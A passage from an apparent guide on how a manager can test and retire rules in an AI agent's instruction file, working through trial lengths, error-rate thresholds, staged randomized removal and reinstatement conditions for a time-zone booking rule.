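| 20 minutes | 3 every 2 months | 2.5% | 2 months |
| 1 hour | 1 every 2 months | 0.8% | 6 months |
| 4 hours | 1 every 8 months | 0.2% | 2 years |
| 20 hours | 1 every 40 months | 0.04% | 10 years |

If the office instead set a fixed limit per exposure, such as an error rate below 1% regardless of the time lost, the time needed would grow as the bookings became rarer. The next table compares the two rules for a mistake that wastes 20 minutes.

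| Bookings across time zones | Time to show a rate below 1% | Error rate tolerable under the cost rule | Time to show that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 5 months | 2.5% | 2 months |
| One every two days | 20 months | 10% | 2 months |
| One a week | nearly 6 years | 35% | just under 2 months |
| One a month | 25 years | any | none |

In the last row, even an agent that got every booking wrong would waste only 20 minutes a month, which is less time than keeping the rule takes, so the manager can delete the rule without a trial. The formula would still give two months, because it assumes that the tolerable error rate is small.

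It also assumes that the task mix is stable, that exposures are independent and that someone notices every failure.

The frequency cancels only if K is a fixed monthly amount. Suppose the rule's only burden is that looking up the offsets adds 30 seconds to each booking. K is then proportional to the number of bookings, and the tolerable error rate is 30 seconds divided by 20 minutes, or 2.5%, however many bookings there are. The trial therefore needs 119 clean bookings, which would take more than two years in an office that makes one a week.

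Using the upper bound is cautious. A manager who only wanted to minimize the expected time lost could use an average estimate of the failure rate. If all monthly failure rates seemed equally plausible before the trial, the average after t clean months would be 1/t failures a month, so the trial would take C/K months, a third as long. But the manager usually knows more than that, because the baseline shows how the agent did without the rule. It got 5% of bookings wrong, or three a month, which would waste an hour a month, twice the time it takes to keep the rule. If the agent is otherwise unchanged, the trial will almost certainly fail, since an agent with a 5% error rate has only a 0.2% chance of getting 119 bookings right in a row. A trial is worthwhile when there is reason to expect a better result, such as a new model or a better calendar tool.

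Reducing C can be quicker than waiting. Suppose the office adds a software check that blocks wrong bookings, and each blocked draft takes the agent a minute to redo. At the baseline rate, the agent would then spend three minutes a month redoing drafts. The written rule would no longer be worth 30 minutes, even though the agent still makes the mistake as often as before.

For a single line in a file, K may be much less than 30 minutes. If it is one minute, a trial for a 20-minute mistake takes five years, and the manager might as well keep the line. A long file takes up time because it has many such lines. If the manager switches off 30 of them at once, K for the group is 30 minutes and the trial takes two months. Passing the trial would show that the group as a whole took more time than it saved, although it could still contain one useful rule and 29 useless ones. Rules that prevent very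 serious mistakes don't belong in such a group.

### Retiring a rule in stages

The manager should start logging every exposure while the rule is still in force, recording the request, the attendees' locations, the resulting booking and whether anyone checked it. The log should also include the six original failures. The manager can then get f from the log and reuse the requests in later tests.

Before switching off a rule, the manager decides how long the trial will last and what will end it. For a mistake that wastes 20 minutes, the trial could require 119 bookings with no errors, or 188 with at most one. The no-error plan limits the damage because the manager ends the trial and restores the rule after the first wrong booking.

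The manager then removes the rule from half of the bookings, chosen at random, because choosing the easy ones would make the agent look better than it is. Each booking made without the rule is checked before the invitation goes out, so an error during the trial wastes a minute or two instead of 20. At 30 such bookings a month, the 119 bookings take four months instead of two, but the manager can use the other half to see how the agent performs with the rule over the same period. If two rules might prevent the same errors, such as the time zone rule and a rule to confirm the hour with attendees, the manager should remove one and finish its trial before starting on the other, because the agent might do well without either one alone but badly without both.

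Four months of ordinary bookings may include no clock changes and no calls with Kathmandu. The manager can remove the rule from a copy of the agent and test that copy on the saved failures and on made-up requests for the rare cases. *BetaMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar step into a memory system for robots, which must test any change to its memory rules on separate replays before adopting it. If the copy fails only on clock changes, the manager might replace the rule with a shorter one that covers just those.

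If the agent passes, the manager deactivates the rule but keeps its text. *SkillCycle* (2026), for example, marks a retired rule as inactive and archives its wording. Anthropic's *Dreams* feature, which has a model reorganize an agent's memory, writes a new copy and leaves the original unchanged so that users can reject the result. Behnam and Wang point out that a wrongly kept memory can still be deleted later, but a deleted one can't be tested again.

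The manager also needs a condition for bringing a retired rule back. A single wrong booking isn't enough, because the cost rule tolerates three every two months. The condition could be three wrong bookings in one month. An agent back at its 5% baseline error rate would have a 58% chance of meeting it in any given month, and an 83% chance within two months. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would have less than a 1% chance in any given month. This works only if somebody still notices the mistakes, so the manager should keep watching for them after retiring the rule.

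When the model changes, a retired rule may be needed again and an active one may become unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues tested the same skills on four models, 37% of the skills were safe to retire for at least one model but not for another. Differences in the models' overall strength explained almost none of this variation, so the manager can't assume that a stronger model needs fewer rules or that rules unnecessary for the old model will be unnecessary for the new one. The manager can check each rule by running the saved requests through the new model with and without it.
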